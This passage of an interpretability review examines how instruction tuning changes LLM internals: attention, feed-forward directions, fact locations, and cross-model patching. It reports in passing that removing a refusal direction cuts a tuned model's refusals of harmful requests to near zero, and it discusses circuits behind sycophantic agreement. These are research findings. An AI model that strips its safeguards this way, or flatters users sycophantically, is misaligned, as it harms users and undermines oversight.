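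In the part of the study most relevant to instructions, the researchers put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before each sentence. They compared attention with and without the prefix, counting only attention among the words of the original sentence. The comparison therefore measures how much an instruction changes the processing of the text after it.

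All the models exceeded the reference, especially in the shallower layers. The effect of the prefix fell in LLaMA's deeper layers but rose in those of Alpaca and Vicuna. With the nonsense prefix "Cigarette first steel convenience champion," used as a control, the tuned models' divergence was not significantly higher than LLaMA's in most layers. The extra sensitivity of the tuned models' deep layers is therefore not a reaction to just any added text.

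The reaction to instructions could still be a reaction to any meaningful text. A prefix such as "This sentence comes from a magazine:" would have tested this, because it is meaningful but asks for nothing. Gao and colleagues also conclude that LLaMA was already somewhat sensitive to instructions before tuning, which would favour the routing account. To support that, they would need to show that LLaMA reacts more strongly to instructions than to nonsense, but their discussion of the nonsense prefix compares the tuned models with LLaMA instead. They also recorded attention for only a single next-token prediction, so their data can't show whether a tuned model keeps attending to the instruction as it writes its response.

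### Early heads and deep heads

Wu and colleagues found the effect of instruction tuning in early layers, while Gao and colleagues found it in deep layers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues measured which words an attention head's weights would match, using a method that is reliable only near the input. Gao and colleagues measured where attention actually went, which depends on everything the earlier layers have done.

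If tuning makes some early heads respond more strongly to "translate", those heads copy more information about the request into the vectors of the words that follow. A deep head computes its queries and keys from these altered vectors, so it may attend to different words even if its own weights are unchanged. This change would show up in the word pairs for the early layers and in the divergence for the deep ones. Tuning could also have changed the deep heads' weights in ways that the word pairs miss. Neither study tested whether the early changes cause the deep ones. Doing so would require putting the tuned model's early heads into the base model and checking whether attention in the deep layers changes.

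### Attention weights and causal importance

A high attention weight shows where a head gets its information, but that information may have little effect on the output. The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which can be small, and later layers may not use the result. Many heads also give most of their attention to early positions, often the first, regardless of what the text there means. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes this pattern, called an attention sink, across many model families. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that instruction tuning has an insignificant effect on it. Gao and colleagues dropped the beginning-of-sequence token, where a sink usually forms. This is sensible, but rescaling the remaining weights magnifies the differences between them, by a factor of five if the dropped token had 80% of the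 attention.

Researchers have disputed whether attention can explain a model's output at all since Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that it largely cannot. They found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different attention weights could produce an equivalent prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's evidence on correlation but rejected their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each example, without showing that any trained model would produce them. When a model makes a yes-or-no classification of a film review of about 179 words, many weightings will lead to the same answer, so the existence of another weighting doesn't make the model's own uninformative. Wiegreffe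 and Pinter concluded that attention provides one explanation of a model's answer, though not the only one.

Their experiments support this up to a point. When they forced a model to attend equally to every word, its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on a task about diabetes in hospital records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task. Changing the attention weights on the news task proves little, since the model performs almost as well with equal weights. They then used a trained model's attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while giving similar predictions. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter.

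Wiegreffe and Pinter studied LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, with a single attention layer. Their reply is a good reason not to dismiss attention patterns, but it does not show that the weights of a 32-layer transformer measure causal importance. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words from the input and recorded how soon the model's decision changed. Even for text classifiers, attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone.

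Interventions give stronger evidence. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that shift attention towards the instruction during generation. One of them, InstaBoost, adds a fixed bias towards the instruction tokens in every attention head. These methods can improve instruction following, so greater attention to the instruction can cause better instruction following. Tuning may still improve it in some other way.

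### Newer models

The 2023 studies used models that are now several generations old. More recent work supports the finding that attention on plain text changes little, but it doesn't settle which layers matter most for instructions.

The best evidence that attention patterns remain stable after tuning comes from research on detecting copied models. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed one word in each of 60 prompts, such as "parallel lines never intersect" to "always intersect", and recorded how attention shifted in every head. They reduced each head's shift to three numbers describing its size and structure, then compared the edits' effects between pairs of models. Llama-2-7B and its tuned descendant Vicuna-1.5-7B had a similarity of 0.9986 out of 1. A descendant with 700 billion tokens of further training reached 0.9856, while unrelated model families scored below 0.22.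 The three numbers leave out which words gained or lost attention, and the prompts had no chat template, so tuning could still have changed how the heads process a request in its usual chat format.

Base and tuned models also seem to use many of the same heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looked for heads that represent a task as words in base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The base models had fewer of these heads for most tasks, but their locations largely overlapped with those in the tuned models, and their causal effects were comparable. In the patching experiments of *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same before and after tuning. The correlation between the heads' effects in the two models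 was 0.68 for the early heads and 0.96 for the late heads. Tuning therefore changed the early heads of this sycophancy mechanism more, which loosely agrees with Wu and colleagues.

The overlap may be smaller for harder tasks. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) estimated the importance of attention heads in a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 and found that many became part of its reasoning circuits only after supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's outputs). Far fewer emerged after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Findings about tuning can therefore depend on which training stage a model went through.

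*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) compares two tuned versions of Granite-4.1-3B, rather than a base model and a tuned one, on an example prompt with distracting material. Both versions gave the target instruction about the same share of attention up to layer 20, then diverged sharply from layer 22. This resembles the late effect that Gao and colleagues found. But the two versions already differed in their attention to the distracting material from layer 7, so the depth of the effect depends on what one measures, even within one experiment.

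Ren and Wang (2026) made the most extensive direct comparison in *Automatic or Controlled?*, testing seven base models and eight tuned ones from five families. The models classified nouns such as "tiger" as living or nonliving, and each noun came up four times with other words in between. By the fourth time, every base model favoured the correct answer much more strongly than at first. Most tuned models improved less, and two got worse.

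Most base and tuned models gave the noun's earlier occurrences more attention than an even spread would. This attention correlated with a larger improvement in the base models, but the correlation was close to zero in the tuned models. Ren and Wang then disabled the ten heads whose attention best predicted the improvement. In the Llama 3 base model, the gain in the log-probability margin between the right and wrong answers fell from 6.89 to 2.62, whereas disabling random heads left it at 6.12. In the tuned version, disabling the ten heads reduced the gain only from 2.05 to 1.97. Ren and Wang conclude that both kinds of model retrieve the earlier occurrence, but the tuned model filters its effect on the answer.

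That is plausible, and it would mean that similar attention patterns can have quite different consequences before and after tuning. However, the test does not compare the base and tuned models on equal terms. Attention barely predicted the improvement in the tuned models, so the ten heads that predicted it best may have been close to a random choice, and disabling them would have little effect in any case. Other heads in the tuned models could still be responsible for the improvement. The tuned models also received the prompts in their chat templates and the base models did not, so the format may account for part of the difference.

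## Stored knowledge in the feed-forward layers

Attention heads can bring the instruction to the position where the model has to write "went". Wu and colleagues adopt the view that the feed-forward layers store the knowledge that "went" is the past tense of "go", along with other patterns from pretraining. They claim that tuning "rotates" this knowledge towards the tasks that users ask for, without changing its linguistic structure. That would support the routing account, because the knowledge would stay in the model.

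### Word lists and their labels

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each row of the second matrix is a vector that the layer can add to the residual stream. Single rows tend to mix unrelated meanings, so Wu and colleagues looked for the directions along which the rows vary most. If W̃ is the second matrix after subtracting each column's average, these principal directions are the vectors v that satisfy

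W̃ᵀW̃ v = λv,

where a larger λ means that more of the variation lies along v. The researchers kept the top 300 directions in each of the 32 layers, or 9,600 per model. For each direction they listed the 15 words whose output vectors reach furthest along it.

ChatGPT then summarised each list in a short phrase or answered "Cannot Tell". It used only that phrase to choose the tasks the concept could serve and the concept's linguistic level. The researchers repeated the labelling five times and averaged the results.

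| Label | Vicuna | LLaMA | p-value | Mistral-Instruct | Mistral | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 53.5% | 51.5% | 0.015 | 53.5% | 54.1% | 0.20 |
| Coding | 29.5% | 28.6% | 0.035 | 31.9% | 29.7% | 0.00001 |
| Maths | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.52 | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.005 |
| Translation | 25.3% | 26.3% | 0.041 | 23.3% | 24.1% | 0.24 |
| Phonology | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.63 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.07 |
| Morphology | 17.2% | 16.8% | 0.42 | 19.1% | 19.4% | 0.06 |
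| Syntax | 7.2% | 7.5% | 0.26 | 5.9% | 5.2% | 0.15 |
| Semantics | 74.7% | 74.7% | 0.94 | 74.5% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The shares for the four tasks add up to more than 100% because one concept can serve several tasks. The shifts between LLaMA and Vicuna are small. The largest, for the writing task, is a net gain of at most about 195 of the 9,600 directions, or on average about six of the 300 in each layer.

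The significance threshold, corrected for eight tests, is again about 0.006, and none of the published p-values for LLaMA and Vicuna is below it. (The p-values closely match ordinary t-tests on the five labelling runs, except for writing, where the printed averages and spreads would give about 0.004, just below the threshold.) In the Mistral family, coding and maths pass. Writing falls slightly there, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the base model already being strong at language. Coding is the best candidate for a real shift because it rises in both families.

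But all five runs label the same word lists, so the spread between them measures only how inconsistently ChatGPT labels them. Even a tiny p-value can therefore show only that ChatGPT reliably labels Vicuna's lists a little differently from LLaMA's, not that a second round of tuning would produce the same shift.

The labels are often doubtful. One list from Vicuna's last layer contains "compressor", "juror", "tremor", "flavor", "investor" and "scissor". ChatGPT labeled it "occupations/jobs" and placed it under semantics, though the obvious link between the words is the ending "-or". It labeled a list from the first layer "adverbs", although that list includes "latte", "curly" and "Sally". The writing label is especially loose. ChatGPT labeled nearly every concept as suitable for writing, so the researchers split the task into daily, literary and professional writing and counted a concept if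 it suited any of them.

The descriptions also don't become steadily more related to user tasks in deeper layers. After tuning, the word "programming" became more common in the descriptions for layers 5–8 and 13–20, but less common in those for layers 9–12 and 21–32.

### Rotation in the weights

None of these figures measures rotation. Measuring it would require comparing the directions themselves, for instance by computing the angles between Vicuna's principal directions and LLaMA's. Label shares can stay level even if every direction rotates, and they can also change without any rotation. For example, a coding direction that moves up from rank 310 to rank 290 enters the count while still pointing the same way.

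Individual directions are unreliable for such a comparison. In Vicuna, the top 300 account for only 22.49% of the variation, so many neighbouring directions must be almost equally strong. When two directions have nearly the same λ, a tiny change in the weights can rotate both by a large angle. Their word lists would then change, even though the layer's computation would be almost the same.

Later work does measure rotation. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its instruction-tuned version, using the singular value decomposition

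W = UΣVᵀ.

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, each with a singular value that measures the strength of their connection. The principal directions of Wu and colleagues are the output directions from the same decomposition, except that their method also subtracts averages. He and Cao found that tuning multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor everywhere and rotated the input and output directions in nearly the same way.

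He and Cao then gave the tuned model the base model's singular values, rescaled by a single factor, in both the attention and the feed-forward matrices. Its score on GSM8K barely changed, from 85.1% to 85.6%, and its score on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, fell from 65.5% to 61.7%. Most of tuning's effect on these scores must therefore come from changes in the directions of the singular vectors. They also undid the rotation of these directions, on one side only and only in the attention matrices, and accuracy dropped to zero. But breaking the match between input and output directions could wreck a model whatever the rotation had encoded, so the collapse is weak evidence about what the model learned from tuning.

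*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect rotation. Rotations preserve the lengths of vectors, so they incur only small penalties under the usual methods of discouraging large weight changes.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, ran a broader test on 12 sequences of post-training, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote each update to the attention and feed-forward matrices in terms of the base matrix's own directions, then removed the part that only strengthens or weakens existing connections from both types of matrix together. For 24 of the 25 training stages that had clearly improved the model, the edited model's average score on five benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, stayed within 4.3 points of the score with the full update. The exception, a small model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points.

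This sounds like strong support for rotation, but the removed part was usually tiny. Outside two of the sequences it made up at most about 1% of the update's squared size, and removing a random piece of equal size also had little effect. What remains after the removal is nearly every other kind of change, including some that lies outside the base matrix's directions altogether. (Qi and colleagues call that last part "routing", in a sense unrelated to the routing account.)

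Together, these measurements make it likely that tuning changes the directions in the weights more than their strengths. They don't show what the directions shift toward, so the claim that they shift toward "user-oriented tasks" still depends on ChatGPT's labels.

### Locations of facts in base and tuned models

Weight analysis involves no prompt, so it can't show whether the model still uses its knowledge in the same way. Du and colleagues tested this by patching, using the pairs of true and false statements that differ only in their subject. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with their Instruct versions, which had full post-training, and with versions that had only SFT.

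Six of their datasets consist of simple statements about cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. For the seventh, they had GPT-4o extract facts from the Tulu data used to train the SFT models, in case tuning changes the facts it covers more than other facts. For each model and dataset, they averaged the effect of a patch at each layer and token position to map where information about the fact influences the answer. The table shows how strongly the tuned models' maps correlate with those of their base models.

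| Statements | Pairs (Llama, Mistral) | Llama Instruct | Llama SFT | Mistral Instruct | Mistral SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City is in country | 238, 229 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| City is not in country | 215, 218 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.968 |
| Number is larger | 406, 389 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| Number is smaller | 487, 249 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.986 |
| Spanish word means | 25, 11 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
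| Spanish word does not mean | 33, 15 | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.986 | −0.078 |
| Facts from tuning data | 55, 37 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The one failure occurred because the SFT version of Mistral tended to answer "TRUE" even to false statements about what Spanish words do not mean, so there was little for a patch to correct. In all other cases, the maps are very similar. Patches mattered at the subject, the object and the last token in both base and tuned models.

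Some of this similarity would appear in any pair of competent models. In the first layers, patching a subject token has much the same effect as changing that part of the city's name in the prompt, and in the last layers, the final position has to contain the answer. Comparing Llama with Mistral would show how much of the correlation comes from these two facts alone. The city statements would suit this comparison because both models split them into tokens in the same pattern. The effect of patching the object is more informative. The country's name is the same in both statements, so a patch there can change the output only after attention has moved information about the city to that position.

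The way Du and colleagues processed the maps also hides some differences. They rescaled each map to its own range and set everything in the lower half to zero. Even if patches had half the effect in the tuned model at every location, the two maps would be identical. Despite the high correlations, single locations could differ by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Llama's "smaller than" statements.

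The patches replace the whole residual-stream vector, which contains the output of attention as well as feed-forward layers. The maps therefore show where information about a fact is available, not necessarily where it is stored, although Du and colleagues call these places "knowledge storage locations". *Moir* (2026) tests storage more directly by tracing the effect of the feed-forward layers themselves on factual recall. In OLMo 2 7B, the effect peaked at layer 11 in the base model and layer 12 in the tuned one, with similar strength (0.340 and 0.308). In the other two pairs of models tested, the base and tuned peaks were also at similar layers, though sometimes sharper after tuning. These findings agree with the patching results and are better evidence that facts stay in roughly the same layers.

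### Facts moved from one model to the other

Tuning could leave a fact in the same layer but change its form so that one model can't use the other's version. To test this, Du and colleagues patched one model's vectors for a true statement into the other model's run on the false statement. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but vectors from the tuned model often failed to restore the base model's preference for "TRUE". They conclude that tuning preserves the base model's representations of knowledge and also develops new ones.

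The first conclusion is well supported. If the tuned model's later layers needed facts in a new form, the base model's vectors would not change its answer. The second is less secure because tuning may have shifted the vectors slightly and adapted the later layers to match, while the base model's later layers were never trained on the shifted vectors. The same fact would then fail to transfer even though tuning had added no new knowledge. Du and colleagues also present these results only as heat maps, without a failure rate to show what "often" means.

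Du and colleagues also found that some other internal features stayed stable through tuning while others changed. A truth probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the tuned models as probes trained on those models, though a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Adding the base model's truth direction also flipped the tuned models' answers about as effectively as adding their own. Removing the tuned Llama's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, whereas removing the base model's refusal direction left them at 95%. The neurons examined as a possible source of changed confidence were largely the same before and after tuning, so these neurons do not explain that change.

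The patching results support the routing account's claim that tuning largely preserves what the model already has, at least for simple facts in models of about this size. But recalling that Paris is in France is much simpler than correcting a sentence or writing an email, and pretraining would also have covered most of the facts from the tuning data.

Du and colleagues' experiments don't test whether tuning changes which abilities a prompt calls up, since the four solved examples in each prompt had already shown the base model what to do. They leave instruction following to future work because they found it hard to define and to verify in a base model. A test would have to hold the knowledge fixed and vary the request. For example, researchers could ask both models to correct "She go to school yesterday." and then to translate it, and check whether tuning changes which feed-forward components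 respond.

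## Patching single components from one model into the other

Du and colleagues moved facts between models by replacing the whole residual-stream vector at a position. That vector is the sum of everything earlier layers have written there, so their patches can't show which component supplied the fact, or whether the tuned model relies on the same components as its base. To find out, researchers patch one component at a time. For an attention head, cross-model patching has four steps:

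1. Run the tuned model on a prompt and record the head's output at one token position.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt and note its answer.
3. Run the base model again, but replace the output of the same head at the same position with the recorded vector. Everything else in the base model runs with its own weights.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved towards the tuned model's answer.

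Ordinary activation patching copies activations between runs of one model on different prompts. Here the two runs use the same prompt but different models, so any difference between their activations comes from instruction tuning. If patching one head's output from the tuned model into the base model makes it write "went" after the grammar prompt, the base model's later layers must be able to use that output. Swapping a whole stack of layers or the KV cache changes far more at once, so it reveals less about any single component.

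### Entity tracking in LLaMA

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method to explain a puzzling side effect of training. The task was entity tracking, or keeping track of which thing has which property. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with a clause such as "Box F contains the". Because the list names each object before its box and the last clause names the box first, a model can't succeed by finding an earlier copy of the clause and repeating the next word.

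The study compared the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was trained on conversations. Goat was trained on synthetic arithmetic with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and FLoat was trained on the same arithmetic without LoRA. On 500 prompts testing a skill with no obvious connection to arithmetic, LLaMA was right 66% of the time and Vicuna 67%, but arithmetic training raised accuracy to 82% in both Goat and FLoat.

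To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching, which replaces the signal along one connection between two components. For each of 300 prompts they wrote a noise prompt with other objects, labels and a different question. They then sent the noise prompt's signal along one connection at a time and calculated

(p_patched − p_original) / p_original,

where p is the probability of the correct object. The most negative scores mark the connections that matter most. Starting from the output and working backwards, they found four groups of heads. Structure readers collect information about the clause "The apple is in Box F" at its box label. Position detectors pick this up at the label in the last clause, and position transmitters carry it to the last token. There, value fetchers use it to attend to "apple" and copy the word.

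The heads' names come mostly from a second experiment. In one example, the first prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The second puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and asks about Box C. The researchers patched heads from the second prompt into the first. The model should then answer "computer" if the heads carry the object, or "cross", the third object in the first prompt, if they carry its position. Other prompts tested whether heads carry the box's label. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters carried the position. The structure readers carried none of the three, so their name is based only on where they attend.

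LLaMA thus finds the apple largely by its place in the list. This position seems to be a running count of boxes and their objects. When the second prompt began with irrelevant text, patching the position transmitters still produced the expected object 35% of the time. When the second prompt had three additional boxes before the relevant one, this fell to 20%.

### The same heads in the fine-tuned models

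To test the circuit alone, Prakash and colleagues kept its 72 heads, counting a head once for each position where it acts, and replaced the output of every other head with its average. LLaMA still scored 66%. The same heads scored 65% in Vicuna, 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat, which is 97%, 89% and 88% of the full models' scores. Random sets of heads scored 1% at most, but that baseline is easy to beat because losing most of the important heads would make any model fail. A more informative result is that Goat restricted to LLaMA's circuit did better than the full LLaMA, so tuning must have improved a circuit that already existed.

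The researchers also searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch.

| Group | Heads in LLaMA | Heads in Goat (shared with LLaMA) | Heads in FLoat (shared with LLaMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 (5) | 38 (5) |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 (16) | 40 (15) |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 (6) | 29 (7) |
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 (27) | 68 (27) |
| Total | 72 | 175 (54) | 175 (54) |

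They describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of LLaMA's and conclude that tuning added components. I would not put much weight on the circuits' sizes.

The difference in size partly reflects where the search began, with 90 heads in LLaMA but 200 in the arithmetic models, because path patching has no natural cut-off. The term "superset" is also only approximate, since a quarter of LLaMA's heads are missing from the matching group in each arithmetic model, and five of LLaMA's value fetchers appear among Goat's position transmitters instead.

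The extra heads do not seem to be new to the task either. When the researchers kept only the heads of Goat's circuit in LLaMA and replaced the outputs of the others with averages, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. That closes about two thirds of the gap to Goat without changing any weights. The researchers suspect that some of LLaMA's heads make the correct object a less likely answer, and that averaging removes their effect. If so, much of the better performance was already available in the base model, as expected under the routing account. The gain depends on which heads are kept, though, since FLoat's circuit raised LLaMA's accuracy only to 69%. The averaged outputs may also help by supplying information common to all the prompts, such as the fact that the answer is an object.

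To find the source of the improvement, the researchers took the outputs of each group of heads from Goat or FLoat and patched them into LLaMA on the same prompt. Patching in the value fetchers' outputs raised LLaMA's performance to that of the fine-tuned model, and patching in the position transmitters' outputs produced a substantial part of the gain. From this and the earlier experiments, they conclude that the fine-tuned models do better mainly because they handle positional information better.

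Patching the value fetchers has the larger effect but is weaker evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Value fetchers write the object itself into the last position, so patching them comes close to giving LLaMA the answer, and it would work even if Goat had found the object in a quite different way. Position transmitters supply only a position, so when their output helps, LLaMA's own value fetchers must have used it to find the right object. The two models therefore share at least this part of the mechanism. Du and colleagues, however, found that vectors from a tuned model often failed in its base model. One possible reason for the difference is that they replaced the whole residual-stream vector, while patching a few heads' outputs changes only part of it.

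None of the patches came from a model trained to follow instructions. Vicuna was the only such model in the study, and its one-point advantage over LLaMA is smaller than the sampling error for 500 prompts, so there was no clear gain to trace to a component. Conversation training left the circuit almost unchanged in Vicuna. The idea that instruction tuning improves other abilities by strengthening existing circuits is an inference from the results of arithmetic training. The prompts also contain no request, so the experiments don't test how a model recognises one.

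### Heads in instruction-tuned models

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* does compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The researchers patched each Llama-3.1-8B model separately and then compared the heads, so no vector passed from one model to the other. To measure an early head's effect, they took its output from a plain question and put it into the same question with a wrong suggestion added. For a late head, they put the output into a version with no suggestion, in which the right answer and a wrong one had swapped labels. In both cases they calculated

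(Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_plain − Δ_altered),

where Δ is the logit of the model's answer to the plain question minus the logit of its answer to the altered one. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the original preference completely.

The two models' strongest heads overlap far more than chance would predict. The early layers contain 544 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. The late heads, which retrieve the answer, had nearly the same average effect before and after tuning (0.117 and 0.118), while the average for the early heads more than doubled. Because the formula divides by the total shift within each model, this increase means a larger share of the suggestion's influence passed through the early heads after tuning. It does not show how much stronger the influence was overall.

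The early heads seem to carry a reference to the suggested answer rather than the answer itself. In the tuned model, the researchers moved head outputs from one trivia question to an unrelated one. Outputs from late heads made the wrong answer suggested in the first question considerably more likely, while those from early heads had about a fifth of that effect. A reference would have a weak effect here because the new prompt doesn't contain what it refers to. The position transmitters in LLaMA also carry a reference to something in the prompt, and their signal also became more effective after fine-tuning. The parallel is only suggestive, since it rests on two tasks and two very different kinds of training.

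An informal exercise illustrates patching with an actual request, though it used only one prompt and so is not evidence about instruction following in general. The base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B were given a request to rephrase the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog", and the prompt ended just before the replacement for "quick". The tuned model scored "swift" 7.37 logits above "quick", while the base model scored "quick" 1.02 logits above "swift". Moving the output of one head in layer 30 from the tuned model to the base model closed 20% of the gap between them, and no other head closed more than 6%. This head made repeating a word less likely in both models, but its attention to "quick" rose from 0.37 to 0.85 after tuning.

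### Moving weights instead of activations

The head in layer 30 could attend more to "quick" because its own weights changed, or because earlier layers send it different information. Activation patching can't separate these explanations, since the head's output depends on both its weights and its inputs. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied a component's tuned weights, rather than its output, into the base model. The component then receives the base model's inputs, so any improvement must come from the change in its weights.

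They tested instructions about the form of a response, such as writing in capital letters, avoiding commas or adding a title. No single token shows whether a model is following such an instruction throughout its response, so they used an internal measure. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between its residual-stream vectors at one position. This gave a direction v for each layer. They kept the layer at which adding v to the base model best restored the behaviour, and scored each component c by

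E(c) = average of [F(base with tuned c) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)],

where F is the similarity between a model's vector at that layer and v. A score of 0.1 means that one component's weights recover a tenth of the difference between the models.

The components were attention heads and individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. Sun and colleagues also ran cross-model activation patching with the same measure. On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mainly identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in shallow ones. Disabling a few of those heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Disabling the shallow neurons reduced performance even more, and restoring them recovered much more. The researchers infer that the neurons produce a signal about the instruction, which the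 middle heads gather and pass on. Activation patching finds the heads because the signal runs through them, but it tends to miss the neurons where the signal starts.

This explanation is plausible and draws a useful distinction, but the method favours neurons over heads. It replaces all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, because in many models several heads share the same keys and values. A head that changed through its keys or values would therefore score too low. Components that changed together also score too low when they are moved one at a time. For example, if tuning altered a late head to use a new signal from an early neuron, the head's weights will do little in a base model that doesn't produce that signal.

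For further support, the researchers traced backwards from the 20 heads that ranked highest in activation patching to the neurons that feed into them. In models of three sizes, these neurons overlapped with those found by weight patching by 34% to 37% on average. Part of this overlap is probably built into the method, because the tracing score multiplies each weight's change during tuning by a gradient. Neurons whose weights changed a lot therefore tend to rank highly, as they do in weight patching.

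Cost is another limit. Scoring every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. An approximation,

change in F ≈ Σ (change in weight) × (gradient of F with respect to that weight),

took 6 and 28 seconds. Its list of the top 1,000 neurons matched 80% of the exact list in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger. At larger sizes, then, the approximation is suitable for choosing candidates but not for identifying particular neurons with confidence.

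The changes from instruction tuning seem partly specific to each kind of instruction, so a general ability to recognise instructions could explain only part of them. When the researchers restored the top 2,000 upstream neurons for one task, that task usually benefited most, though others benefited somewhat. These findings cover six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The researchers left out the other tasks because the direction v was too weak to use, so tasks without a clear internal direction may work differently.

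The weights that determine when a neuron fires predicted its importance better than the weights that determine what it writes. This suggests that tuning often makes existing neurons respond to new inputs.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each internal state from a small selection of learned features. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on six base models and applied them to the tuned versions. Moving from web text to chat data increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base to the tuned model added only 2–3%. Yet where the two models' states differed most, they shared 10% to 50% of their active features. In Gemma-2-2B, only five of the 64 features most specific to harmful requests in the tuned model were also among the 64 chosen in the base model. Removing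 a direction built from the tuned model's 64 features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's 64 left it at about 70%. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly makes existing features respond to new inputs. This favours the routing account, but the rebuilt refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the actual one, and an autoencoder trained on a base model can't represent features which that model lacks, so any new features would be in the part of the state it fails to rebuild.

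### Misleading patches and controls

Patching can put a model into a state it never reaches by itself, and its answer may then reflect the intervention more than normal processing. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, notes that this is especially likely when researchers replace a component's output with zeros. Replacing the output with an average, as Prakash and colleagues did to isolate their circuit, is usually milder, but the average of many outputs may not resemble any of them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also found tentative evidence that some methods of corrupting a prompt make models behave abnormally. They recommend replacing key words with similar ones, which keeps the altered prompt natural.

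A patch can also open a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch only one direction of a vector. Suppose a component's output has two coordinates. The first is 4 for prompt A and 0 for prompt B, but later layers ignore it. The second can affect the answer but is dormant, with a value of 1 for both prompts. Patching from A into B along the diagonal between the two coordinates turns the difference of 4 in the first into an increase of 2 in each. The second coordinate therefore rises from 1 to 3 and changes the answer, even though neither prompt produces a 3.

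Patching the whole component for comparison exposes the problem, because replacing the whole vector leaves the dormant coordinate at 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses an example from Makelov and colleagues in which patching one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer gave −8% on the same scale. Checking that the patched vector has a normal size would not be enough, because the edit along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two states. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful, so the disagreement is partly about what a patch should measure.

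Prakash and colleagues replaced whole head outputs, which avoids this problem within a single model, but a different form of it can occur between two models. If the dormant coordinate is always 1 in the base model and always 3 in the tuned one, patching the whole vector from the tuned model into the base model also copies the 3, which may activate something that the base model never uses.

One control is to patch from the tuned model on a different prompt. If the position transmitters carry a position, their output from a prompt whose answer is third in the list should make LLaMA name the third object in its own prompt. If output from any prompt helps equally, the patch carries a constant difference between the models. Prakash and colleagues moved positions between prompts within each model, but when they patched between models, they always gave both the same prompt. A constant difference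 could still be important for instruction following, because what tuning adds might be a signal that always makes later layers answer a user.

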